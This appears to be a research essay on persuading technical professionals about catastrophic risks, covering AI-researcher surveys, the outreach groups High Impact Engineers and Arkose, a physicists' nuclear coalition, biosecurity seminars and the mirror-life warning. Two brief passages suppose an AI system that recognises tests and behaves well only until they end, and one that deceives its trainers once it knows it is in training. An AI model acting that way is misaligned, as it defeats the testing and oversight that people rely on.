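Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of persuasion. Each person read one of four passages, assigned at random, and answered the same nine questions before and after. The passages were Russell's essay, which had also been in the pilot; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a news story that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but no passage had a clear effect on their beliefs.

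Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage. With groups so small, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point on a five-point scale, which would be a very good result for five minutes' reading. The passages may have worked a little, but the experiment makes it unlikely that a short essay transforms a typical researcher's views. Readers' complaints were similar to those in the pilot. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trend lines into the future.

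Agreement can also be shallow. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated, so many people in an audience may say that safety matters without being persuaded of the scale of the risks.

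### What AI researchers worry about

The larger surveys appear to contradict each other. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16.2%. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came well ahead.

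The two results are compatible. Someone can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still be more troubled by fake videos, which are already here. The second survey also allowed only one worry, which makes every worry look rare, and even its most popular category got less than 11%. Its coders counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together the three come to about 8%, close to misinformation at 8.8%, though the true total may be a little lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

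Each team can fairly criticise the other's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the earlier survey, and argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions take an existential-risk perspective from the start. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. But their own question can't distinguish a researcher who considers extinction impossible from one who ranks it second. An organiser needs to know both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much they think about it, and the surveys suggest that researchers take the possibility fairly seriously but don't spend much time on it.

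Selection bias could affect either result. Roughly 14% of the approximately 20,000 people invited to the earlier survey answered it, and the later survey's final sample was about 4% of the nearly 100,000 people invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), which fits Gates's interviews. But they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so convincing researchers that human-level AI is coming could backfire.

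Some of the 2022 findings are now out of date. Gates and Hobbhahn held most of their conversations before ChatGPT was released, when a researcher could reasonably say that nothing in current AI pointed towards human-level systems. Among interviewees who expected such AI at all, only about a third thought it would come within 50 years. By October 2023, AI Impacts, the research group behind the Grace survey, found that researchers' expected date for human-level performance had become one to five decades earlier in just over a year. Hobbhahn used to ask people to imagine what a successor to GPT-3 could do in ten years, which is now much easier to imagine. Basic awareness of AI alignment has probably grown too. In 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it, while about two-thirds of Field's later and more safety-minded sample knew at least a little about it.

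Even O'Donovan and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2026, collected their answers in June and July 2024, and more recent evidence suggests that alarm has spread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 several pioneers of the field publicly backed the researcher's warning. Christiano, whose talk came sixth in the pilot, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Researchers who will listen only to other AI researchers can now hear the warning from many more of them, which may help the blunt message more than any rewording would.

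An organiser who tested a pitch on people at a public event about AI risk would learn very little about how an engineering department would receive it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, surveyed before the event began, gave an average probability of 50.5% to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, about three times the figure the researchers gave in 2023.

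Other findings from 2022 have held up better. Researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2024 still worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI escaping control. Researchers' preference for problems close to their own work comes from how academic careers are structured, which ChatGPT did not change.

### A message people like and a message that matters

Technical people are more receptive to a gentle technical message, but they may respond by relabelling their work. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics who asked how to contribute were more interested in describing their existing topic as AI safety than in changing it, and he admits to having done so himself. This is sensible in their situation, since relabelling a paper takes an afternoon and may attract a new funder, while changing fields can leave a doctoral student without the publications needed for the next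 job.

Relabelling is harmful if it takes money or attention from more relevant work, and it misleads anyone who measures the size of the field by counting papers with "safety" in the title. A harder problem arises when researchers sincerely want to help but work on the wrong thing because they have heard only the gentle version of the argument. Suppose an engineer learns that AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and builds a better test for such failures. The test is useful for a medical scanner, which can't detect that it is being tested. But it may be useless for a system capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it ends, and an engineer who hasn't heard of that possibility has no reason to design for it.

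One commenter on the pilot raised this worry about the better-liked readings, several of which are less direct about existential risk. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and might look out for its results. Nobody has followed up with people who read the posts or watched the talk to test these guesses.

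There are also good arguments for a gentle approach. Researchers who never change their research topic still review papers, teach students and advise funders, and Hobbhahn came to think that it matters more than he had expected whether they see AI safety as reasonable or as science fiction. An uncontroversial introduction may also start people thinking, so that months later they reach the more alarming conclusion themselves or are more willing to hear it. On this view, suggesting a subject is more respectful than pushing a conclusion because it leaves listeners free to decide that the speaker is wrong.

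A commenter found that reasoning frightening, because organisers who choose arguments for how well they persuade will end up with persuasive arguments whether or not they are true. A related criticism was that the pilot took the arguments for granted and treated researchers' resistance as a problem of presentation. Knowledgeable people who call an argument speculative may have found a weakness in it. Some of the researchers' objections from 2022 have held up poorly, particularly those about how far AI was from human abilities. Others, such as the hope that testing and oversight will catch problems in time, are still open questions that safety researchers work on. Organisers who treat these objections as mistakes to correct won't learn from the people best able to answer them.

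An argument can be technical without being gentle, which makes the trade-off milder than it first appears. Hobbhahn recommends, among other openings, the claim that a sufficiently powerful system has an incentive to deceive its trainers once it understands that it is in training. This claim mentions neither extinction nor the far future, and a machine learning researcher can start thinking about how to test it straight away. Yet it includes most of what safety researchers think makes AI dangerous, and anyone who works on it seriously will be doing relevant work. An opening about systems that make mistakes on unusual data is just as technical but leaves out that danger.

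So it is probably better to choose a technical problem that matters *because* of the serious risk, explain it in the listener's own terms, and say plainly where the concern leads when they ask. Hobbhahn's habit of waiting for the question seems fine for a five-minute chat at a poster, but less so for someone about to spend years on the work, who ought to know why others think it is important. The easiest way to check for relabelling is to ask what the researcher would now do differently. The conversation has achieved something if they describe a new experiment, but probably not if they would only add a paragraph to the introduction.

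Much of this difficulty is specific to AI, where the most useful work can depend on accepting a disputed claim about future machines. A ventilation engineer can improve a filtration standard without accepting any such claim. Biologists are in between. Many already accept that somebody could misuse their research, but how bad they think the misuse could get will affect which experiments they consider too dangerous to publish.

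## Two organisations that approached technical professionals directly

Vael Gates's interviews in 2022 suggested that an hour's conversation could sometimes change how an ML researcher thought about AI risk. Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered such conversations as a regular service. High Impact Engineers was already doing something similar for engineers outside software. Each organisation talked individually with more than 300 people and ran out of money after about two years.

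### High Impact Engineers

The group began as EA Engineers in April 2022 at an EA conference in Boston. It started with a chat server, a newsletter and one-to-one career advice. Its founders were engineers. According to the old High Impact Engineers website, Jessica Wen had a degree in materials science and had worked as a mechanical engineer for a car company, and Sean Lawrence had a doctorate in aerospace engineering. Wen announced the group on the EA Forum on 4 July 2022 and dropped "EA" from its name later that month.

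In early September 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the EA community, approved a six-month planning grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that handled the fund's payments, then paused them, and Wen was still waiting for the money at least three weeks later. In March 2023 the team applied for a longer grant but received only six more months of funding. It applied again in early November, but the fund refused, and Open Philanthropy also turned it down.

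Over two years the team met about 350 engineers individually, online and at EA conferences. It held meetups at 15 of these conferences, with 225 attendances in all. It released 16 podcast episodes and wrote 15 guides to engineering work in nine cause areas. Its newsletter and chat group each grew to at least 270 members.

In December 2023 High Impact Engineers surveyed its community and collected case studies for an impact report. In July 2024 it announced that it would continue only with volunteers, and described the survey results without giving figures. It reported "some evidence" that members had changed their attitudes and behaviour, and said some were in the middle of career changes that the group had supported to some extent. It said one-to-one meetings had done most to help people change careers. The team asked grantmakers and other community builders whether the results justified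 more funding, and still found it hard to tell. It judged its impact to have been "middling", which is easier to believe because the announcement wasn't an appeal for money.

According to the announcement, some members joined training programmes run by EA-linked organisations, including BlueDot Impact. Others started local engineers' groups in Kenya, Denmark and the UK, or won places at a Princeton school on science and global security. Members found jobs in fields ranging from alternative proteins to climate change. A funder who cared only about existential risk would have discounted much of this. The announcement also doesn't give numbers for any of these outcomes.

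High Impact Engineers is a mixed case because it chose its audience by profession but met many of its members at EA events. Engineers at EA conferences have usually heard of existential risk already and need to know what they can do about it as engineers. On its old website, the organisation promised more impactful work by physical engineers "across the globe", but in its closing announcement it defended a narrower aim, a hub for "engineers in EA". According to matthes (2025), in *High Impact Engineers is back*, these engineers often feel alone at EA events and find few resources there.

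The group tried to reach engineers outside EA. In 2023 Wen, who preferred outreach to integration, reported that university sessions on existential risk had gone well and that the team planned to approach professional engineering institutes within six months. The second grant lasted only six months, and the achievements listed in the closing announcement include no work with the institutes. So the group may never have properly tried the part of its plan closest to pure targeted outreach.

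When the paid work stopped, volunteers took over the career conversations and conference meetups. The chat group became a channel within EA Anywhere, an online EA group, so engineers with no interest in EA now had to enter an EA space to stay in touch. The old website later went offline.

Amanda Matthes relaunched High Impact Engineers on 13 October 2025 with a new website and forum. The group is still closely tied to EA. It held its online kick-off straight after an EA conference, EA Connect, and a London party on 10 December drew 44 people (High Impact Engineers, 2025). It ran the party with a group for effective altruists in technology, and the programme included a talk on whether EA undervalues engineering.

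Matthes put the forum on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, partly because it was free and many engineers already had accounts. A former materials engineering student replied that none of their courses, internships or research projects had used it, and that its jargon made them think "this is a space for software engineers". Matthes answered that the forum required no coding and promised to make the instructions more welcoming. Even someone who knows engineers well can misjudge what a particular kind of engineer will find familiar. High Impact Engineers now has no funding, and Matthes maintains the website.

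### Arkose

Arkose started with far more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a $683,000 grant for Arkose's general support. Calls began in December 2023, and Gates held the first 150 or so. Victoria Brook, who had worked for several small AI safety organisations, took over as director in mid-2024.

Each week Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 ML professionals, inviting them to book a call. Most had had work accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading ML conferences. Only 2.3% responded. Of the 311 calls Arkose held by June 2025, 179 came from emails to conference authors. At that response rate, Arkose would have needed about 7,800 emails to get 179 calls even if everyone who replied had booked one, so it probably sent more.

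The other callers came through referrals or applied through the website. Many had already been in touch with organisations such as 80,000 Hours or MATS and knew the subject better.

Arkose told a prospective supporter that its emails varied only in coarse ways, such as whether the recipient worked at a university or a company. The adviser tailored the conversation to the person's work during the call, which lasted 37 minutes on average. She explained why people worry about large-scale risks from AI, discussed safety research close to the caller's field, and suggested jobs, grants or reading. Brook often stressed that AI safety was a legitimate field, with papers accepted at leading conferences and funding available for projects. With professors, she also mentioned open grants. Only 4% of callers had more than one call, but 114 people set goals for Arkose to check later, and Arkose could introduce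 callers to any of 41 experts.

This reached people whom EA events would probably have missed. Arkose judged that 46% of those who came through the emails had known nothing about AI safety and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Geographic reach was limited. Of the callers whose location Arkose knew, 90% were in the US, the UK or Europe.

The number of strangers willing to take a call also seemed to be shrinking. The response rate fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook, according to a funding request by Arkose. Arkose attributed the fall to having ranked its contacts in late 2023 and emailed the most promising first, and to Brook's British working hours, which were awkward for Americans. Gates's Stanford background may also have helped, though Arkose doesn't mention it. The calls seem to have remained about as useful after the change of director, since 76% of those who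 gave feedback on a call with Brook said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates.

A falling response rate is a bigger problem for a service that wants to grow than for one that stays small. Arkose thought that with another skilled adviser it could hold up to 800 calls a year. If 58% of those calls had come from email, the same share as in its final total, and 1.7% of recipients had booked a call, Arkose would have needed to send about 27,000 emails a year. Even 500 emails a week would total only 26,000. Arkose was therefore looking for other audiences. It had tried approaching cybersecurity professionals, and thought some astrophysicists might move into AI safety fairly quickly because they have experience with ML and very large datasets.

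### What Arkose's results cost

Arkose's main result was that 78% of callers who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% gave feedback. If nobody else's involvement sped up, the share of all callers was 0.78 × 0.52, or about 41% (roughly 126 people). If the callers who gave no feedback resembled those who did, it was 78% (about 243 people). The true share is probably in between, because people who got nothing from a call have less reason to fill in a form, but busy people also skip forms after useful calls.

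Arkose asked donors for $300,000 to run for a year and expected to hold about 300 calls, so it put the cost at about $1,000 a call. Dividing that by 78% gives roughly $1,300 per reported acceleration, and dividing it by 41% gives roughly $2,500.

The budget was somewhat optimistic. Arkose averaged about 200 calls a year over 19 months, so $300,000 a year comes to about $1,500 a call. Dividing all the money Arkose is known to have received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($693,000, including a later $10,000 grant) by all 311 calls gives a higher figure, about $2,200 a call. That figure includes the cost of months of preparation and of the website, which lists papers, jobs and researchers and may have helped people who never had a call.

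| Basis for the cost of a call | Cost per call | Cost per acceleration if silent callers resemble the rest | Cost per acceleration if silence counts as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose's budget for 300 calls a year | $1,000 | $1,300 | $2,500 |
| The same budget at Arkose's actual pace | $1,500 | $1,900 | $3,700 |
| All known grants divided by all calls | $2,200 | $2,900 | $5,500 |

None of these is the cost of a career change. Arkose asked people immediately after the call how much they thought it would change their involvement, so the answers were forecasts, given to an organisation that had just spent half an hour helping them. Most of the forecasts were also modest. In Arkose's mid-2024 figures, 61.6% of the 86 people who answered expected an acceleration of up to three months, 13.9% expected three to twelve months, and 3.5%, or three people, reported a significant change of trajectory.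 That number was still three when Arkose had 115 responses.

The value of an acceleration depends on what the person eventually does. Suppose calls cost $2,000 per acceleration, and each acceleration brings a person's involvement forward by two months. If half of those people later work full time on AI safety, Arkose is paying about $2,000 for each extra month of work. If only 5% do, it is paying about $20,000. For someone who had never heard of AI safety, it isn't clear what the call accelerated, since they had no plans to bring forward.

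Six months after each call, Arkose asked people what actions they had taken, but only 12 had answered by the time of its funding request. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. If those 12 were typical, a quarter of the people Arkose called did new research. Since each call cost $1,000, that is $4,000 for each person who did new research. If those three were the only ones among the 223 people called by then, the cost was about $74,000 each. That second figure is too high, because some of the 223 hadn't yet reached the six-month mark. Either cost could be good value if a professor redirected a laboratory for years, but not if the new research amounted to one relabelled paper.

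Gates had been more successful at following people up after the 2022 interviews, when nearly everyone contacted replied. Arkose sent its callers another form at six months and published a graph of the answers when the organisation closed. But it was cautious about privacy and did not publish specific successes or part of its analysis. Donors could ask for summaries of particularly good and bad calls, which is reasonable, but everyone else has to rely mainly on the immediate forecasts.

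### How the two compare

| | High Impact Engineers | Arkose |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers outside software, many of them already in EA | Experienced ML researchers and engineers, many of them new to AI safety |
| Way of meeting people | EA conferences and online groups, with some university sessions | Cold emails, referrals and applications |
| Main service | Career conversations, meetups and guides to nine cause areas | One call, with reading, introductions and goals |
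| Scale | About 350 engineers in two years | 311 calls in 19 months |
| Published outcome | "Some evidence" of changed behaviour and attitudes | 78% of those who gave feedback said the call sped up their involvement |

The two organisations could fail in opposite ways. An engineer who has travelled to an EA conference already wants to do good, so a conversation about jobs has a decent chance of leading to one, but they might have found that job alone. An ML researcher who answers a stranger's email probably wouldn't have found AI safety so soon otherwise, but has a career to protect and may do nothing. Arkose tried getting more referrals from AI safety organisations and decided that much of the difference it made came from its direct outreach, so it chose to rely on the people who were hardest to persuade.

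High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people in many fields move to higher-impact careers and give more to charity, counts career changes instead. For 2024, it reported 36 career changes and 122 participants in its main training programme. For 2025, it estimated more than 50 career changes and $2.5 million of counterfactual impact, 16.2 times some baseline. If that baseline was its spending, it spent about $154,000, or around $3,000 per career change even if none of the money went towards securing charitable pledges. These are its own estimates, and people who sign up for such a programme already want to change something. But a funder can value a career change much more easily than a feeling of having sped up.

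### Why the money stopped

Neither organisation published a detailed explanation from a funder. The possible reasons are mostly guesses, with better evidence for some than others.

Weak outcome data is the best-supported explanation for High Impact Engineers, because the team admitted that it couldn't tell whether its impact was large enough. Arkose's case is less clear. In its last appeal, Arkose said that several funders had described it as close to their bar but not quite there, and it later said that it had received very little feedback, often none. Both can be true if funders told Arkose that it fell just short but not why. A grantmaker would very likely have wanted more than 12 answers about what people did later, but that is an inference.

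The EA Infrastructure Fund can be quite demanding about evidence. When it considered funding an office in Amsterdam for effective altruists, its managers valued each hour of work there at €50 and estimated a benefit of about €30,000. They also looked for stories of connections that had clearly proved valuable. They found none that they considered "slam dunks", but still gave the office $23,000. It would have been harder to estimate the monetary value of "some evidence" of changed attitudes among engineers.

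The fund was also spending much less. Barnes and Zhang (2023) put its grants at about $11.3 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in roughly the first five months of 2023. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) reported granting about $1.4 million over the next nine and a half months. Average monthly grants therefore fell from about $940,000 to $400,000 and then to less than $150,000. High Impact Engineers applied once in each period, receiving six months of funding the first two times and none the third. The timing suggests that the fall in spending may have contributed to the refusal. However, the fund's 2024 report also mentions $2.3 million in reserve, so the fund had not simply run out of money, although some of the reserve may have arrived after the refusal.

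A change in the fund's strategy probably mattered less. By 2024 the fund tentatively favoured projects that promote EA's general principles over ones that serve a single cause, but this didn't clearly disadvantage High Impact Engineers, which covered nine cause areas. The fund also didn't object to helping particular professions. In June 2023 it had awarded $233,000 for career advice and community building among British civil servants.

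High Impact Engineers complained that six months was too short for a funding cycle. For grants the fund paid out in 2023–24, the median time from application to payment was 57 days, so a group on a six-month grant would have to reapply about four months in. An engineer who hears about vaccine manufacturing in the first month is unlikely to have changed jobs by then. Short grants therefore weaken the outcome data, which weakens the next application. This may be why High Impact Engineers did not get a third grant, but that is only a guess. Funders also have a reason to keep grants short. One of the fund's managers was reluctant to commit 12 months of money to expanding EA Anywhere when shorter experiments were possible.

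Arkose had enough money for about two years, so short grants can't explain its closure. When a commenter asked why funders hadn't been persuaded, Arkose suggested they might fear that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety, but said this was "just a guess". The fear is reasonable, since if 1% of 7,800 recipients came away less receptive, that would be 78 people, compared with the 126 or more who reported an acceleration. But most people delete an unwanted invitation without forming any opinion of the field, and Arkose had deliberately grown slowly to avoid making AI safety look junior or inexpert. It also acknowledged that some people had found its calls actively unhelpful, though it thought this was rare.

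Before it closed, Arkose had also raised the possibility that AI safety might not be short of researchers. Many of the jobs and grants it recommended were already very competitive. A funder who believed the field mainly lacked exceptional people, or managers, could have admired Arkose's calls and still preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Arkose had already argued that this would be a reason to approach senior people, especially academics, who can do safety research without being hired by a safety organisation.

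Arkose may have received its early funding partly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund has an unusually generous procedure. The fund asks several advisers to assess applications and designs its process to favour projects that at least one of them is excited about, even if the others aren't. This helps untested ideas get started, but a project that only one adviser was excited about can then struggle with funders who want broader agreement.

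### Whether closing means the outreach failed

In 2023, Barnes and Zhang warned that, without more donations, the EA Infrastructure Fund would be unable to make about $3.5 million of grants it considered impactful over the following six months. The fund refused 49% of the applications it fully considered in 2022 and 57% in the first part of 2023. Suppose such a fund refuses half of the good projects it sees and 80% of the poor ones. If someone initially thought a project had a 50% chance of being poor, a refusal should raise that estimate by a fairly small amount, to about 62%.

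Every major funder of this kind of work turned Arkose down, but their refusals are weaker evidence than independent judgments would be, because the funders saw the same limited data and probably share advisers and assumptions. They also reportedly found Arkose close to good enough, so its closure is better evidence that it was a borderline investment than that its calls achieved nothing. For High Impact Engineers, the group's own assessment of "middling" is more informative than the funders' refusals. But that assessment covers career support for engineers who were mostly close to EA already, so it is weak evidence of how engineers with no connection to EA would respond.

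Someone who revived Arkose's model could learn much more with little extra effort by offering a call to everyone who replies, but making a randomly chosen half wait six months for theirs. Comparing everyone who got an email with similar authors who didn't would not work, because so few people reply that their later work would barely affect the average. Suppose 180 people replied. If 25% of the early group and 5% of the waiting group had started safety research by the end of the wait, that would be about 22 people against 4 or 5, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. If the shares were 10% and 5%, it would be 9 against 4 or 5, which could easily be chance. The main drawback is that some of the people who were ready to talk when they replied would lose interest during the wait.

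## Working through a profession's own institutions

Arkose had to send thousands of emails to get 179 conference authors on a call. A physicist who gives a talk at a university department's regular colloquium reaches several dozen colleagues, many of whom would have come whatever the subject. Other professions have similar gatherings, along with journals, societies and conferences that their members trust. Raising a risk through these institutions is targeted outreach that doesn't require finding an audience first.

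### Physicists and nuclear weapons

Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, called on fellow physicists to start educating Congress again about the dangers of nuclear weapons. He recalls in Radio Free's *Physicists Form a Coalition to Rein in the Nuclear Threat* (2023) that he got "very little response". But a colleague, Stewart Prager, asked why they didn't do something about it themselves. With Zia Mian, also at Princeton, they applied for funding from the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, which agreed to support what became the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction.

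The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction recruits in two steps. One of a team of 13 scientists with expertise in nuclear arms gives a colloquium at a physics department or national laboratory, then holds a meeting about the coalition. In a presentation to nuclear engineers, the coalition said openly that it educates scientists in order to recruit advocates. This is still targeted outreach, because the network it asks people to join is one of physical scientists.

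By 2022 the coalition had held more than 100 colloquia for more than 4,000 people and had about 850 members, according to APS's *Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction Touts Achievements*. If every member had joined after a talk, just over one in five attendees would have signed up. The real share was probably lower, because some members must have joined in other ways. By comparison, 2.3% of the researchers Arkose emailed responded, though joining a network can take less effort than a call about one's research. Even so, a colloquium looks like a much more efficient way to reach people than a cold email.

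The network has kept growing. CBRNE Central's *Physicists Coalition D.C. Engagement Days* (2024) reports that it had over 1,100 scientists and had held talks at more than 140 institutions. By April 2026 it had more than 2,000 members, according to ACDIS's *From the Lab to Capitol Hill* (2026), a notice for a talk at the University of Illinois.

Members have mostly lobbied. They joined campaigns against resuming explosive nuclear tests, for a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and for a five-year extension of New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons. Advocates sent Congress more than 175 letters about New START, and the Biden administration extended it in early 2021. The letters probably made little difference, since many arms-control groups wanted the same thing and Biden had backed an extension before he was elected. The extension lasted only until 2026, and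 in April that year ACDIS lamented "the absence of sustained diplomatic negotiations among nuclear-armed states". Since 2024 members have also gone to Washington each year to meet policymakers.

The coalition's fellowship for early-career scientists comes closer to changing their careers. Barbara Cruvinel Santiago, a doctoral student at Columbia University, told APS that meeting scientists who worked on policy had made a policy career seem more attainable. Applications tripled in a year. But most of the published figures are counts of talks, attendees and members, so it is hard to tell how many physicists do anything after joining.

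Little of this work requires a physics degree. A specialist in superconductors may know no more about missile policy than a chemist does. The coalition mainly uses physicists' standing, which comes from their predecessors' part in inventing the bomb. Its founders write in the Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach* that physicists inherited a special credibility on nuclear issues, "perhaps more than we deserve".

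### Asking biologists about misuse

Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, who worked in peace studies at the University of Bradford, took a similar approach with biologists, but as outsiders. They wanted scientists to consider whether somebody could misuse their research, a problem known as dual use. Between October 2004 and May 2005 they ran 25 seminars in British university departments, with an average audience of 25. Fewer than a third of the 85 departments they contacted hosted a seminar, though several had no seminar series.

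Rappert and Dando chose existing departmental seminars partly because staff were expected to attend, so biologists who thought weapons had nothing to do with them might come anyway. This reduced the selection bias that weakened Foresight's survey. Rappert and Dando showed slides and asked questions, such as whether scientists should leave some experiments undone or some results unpublished. They then let the audience argue among themselves and mostly withheld their own opinions, because they had found that sharing them tended to shut down the discussion.

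*In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, which Rappert, Chevrier and Dando wrote for a 2006 review of the treaty banning biological weapons, reports little evidence that participants knew the treaty, regarded biological weapons as a substantial threat, or thought that research like theirs could contribute to one. In most groups, fewer than 10% had heard of the mousepox experiment, which is famous among security specialists. Australian researchers reported in 2001 that adding a gene to the mousepox virus let it overcome mice that could normally withstand it, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to a human virus. Across 24 of the British seminars, only 19 of about 600 attendees, roughly 3%, mentioned any relevant facts that the speakers hadn't supplied, and three of the 19 got the facts wrong. However, many attendees never spoke and may have known more than they showed.

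Rappert and Dando then took the seminars abroad. The table shows the main countries they had covered by late 2006.

| Country | Seminars | How they got in | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 25 | Mostly by writing to whoever organised a department's seminars | Low awareness and doubts about restricting research |
| US | 12 | Mostly personal contacts | More knowledge, but broadly similar opinions |
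| South Africa | 7 | A local researcher with links to universities | Sharply divided audiences, some suspicious of the speakers' motives |
| Netherlands | 4 | An endorsement from the national academy of sciences | Few departments accepted, but audiences were a little more open to limits |
| Finland | 2 | The foreign ministry | Government officials attended too |

In the Netherlands, Rappert and Dando arranged only half of the eight seminars they had planned, even though the national academy had written to the directors of research schools to endorse them and a grant covered the pair's travel. They suspected that the people they contacted didn't consider the subject relevant. In South Africa, Chandré Gould, who had studied the country's former biological weapons programme, arranged seven within two weeks, and only one university with an active research programme turned her down. An insider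 with the right contacts seems to have been more useful than a letter from a prestigious institution, though there were too few seminars in each country to prove it.

American scientists knew more about biological weapons, partly because nearly all the institutions involved received money for biodefence research. But they answered the questions in much the same way as everyone else, which is evidence against the view that experts dismiss a risk only because they haven't heard of it. The most common obstacle was a belief that science is inevitable. Participants repeatedly said that if they didn't do an experiment, somebody else would, so there was little point in asking whether it should be done. Others thought British universities weren't the sort of places that should cause concern.

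One audience, made up largely of first-year biology students at a seminar, responded quite differently, leaning towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and adding oversight. Students may not yet have learned the profession's habits of thought, or restrictions may sound more reasonable to people who have no experiments of their own to lose.

Rappert and colleagues concluded that the seminars raised awareness effectively but inefficiently, since each required two speakers to travel to a room of about 25 people. They therefore put a video of a seminar and a role-playing exercise online. They also kept giving seminars in person, and the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research* eventually counted more than 100. The discussions suggest that participants thought about misuse for an hour, but don't show whether anyone designed an experiment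 differently afterwards, which the speakers hadn't asked them to do.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, biologists warned about mirror bacteria, a risk from their own field, and made a specific request. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would reverse both. Immune systems and bacteria's natural predators often recognise their targets by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape them, spread through the environment, and kill people, animals and plants.

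In 1992, two chemists at Purdue University pointed out in a letter to *Science* that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. Few people pursued the warning, because mirror life seemed so remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, later recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, according to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

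The concern that eventually changed these scientists' minds came partly from a funder with close ties to EA. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists Relman then consulted.

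By late 2023 this had become an organised attempt to prove the hypothesis wrong. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he worked through the earlier steps of the immune response and realised that the cells that first detect an invader might miss it. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited him to go through the arguments and counterarguments. The organisers asked scientists for objections and then checked them, so the scientists' expertise was useful from the start.

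The result was a 299-page technical report and an article in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Its 38 authors included Glass, Relman, Esvelt and Hand, and most of the group had been sceptical at first. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs.

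Rappert and Dando's audiences might have replied that somebody would build a mirror bacterium anyway. That objection is stronger when many groups could do the work. Suppose 50 laboratories could do a dangerous experiment and each has a 5% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 92%, and it stays about 92% if one laboratory refuses. With three laboratories, the chance is 14%, and one refusal reduces it to under 10%. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments, so very few groups could realistically try. Adamala and colleagues also suggested monitoring sales of some of the ingredients, to keep the task difficult for anyone who ignored the warning.

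Some of the authors, including Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, gave up their hopes of helping to create mirror life. Adamala had shared the 2019 grant. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the co-authors say they don't believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. This is a rare example of outreach changing established scientists' plans, though they were asked to drop a distant goal rather than leave their careers.

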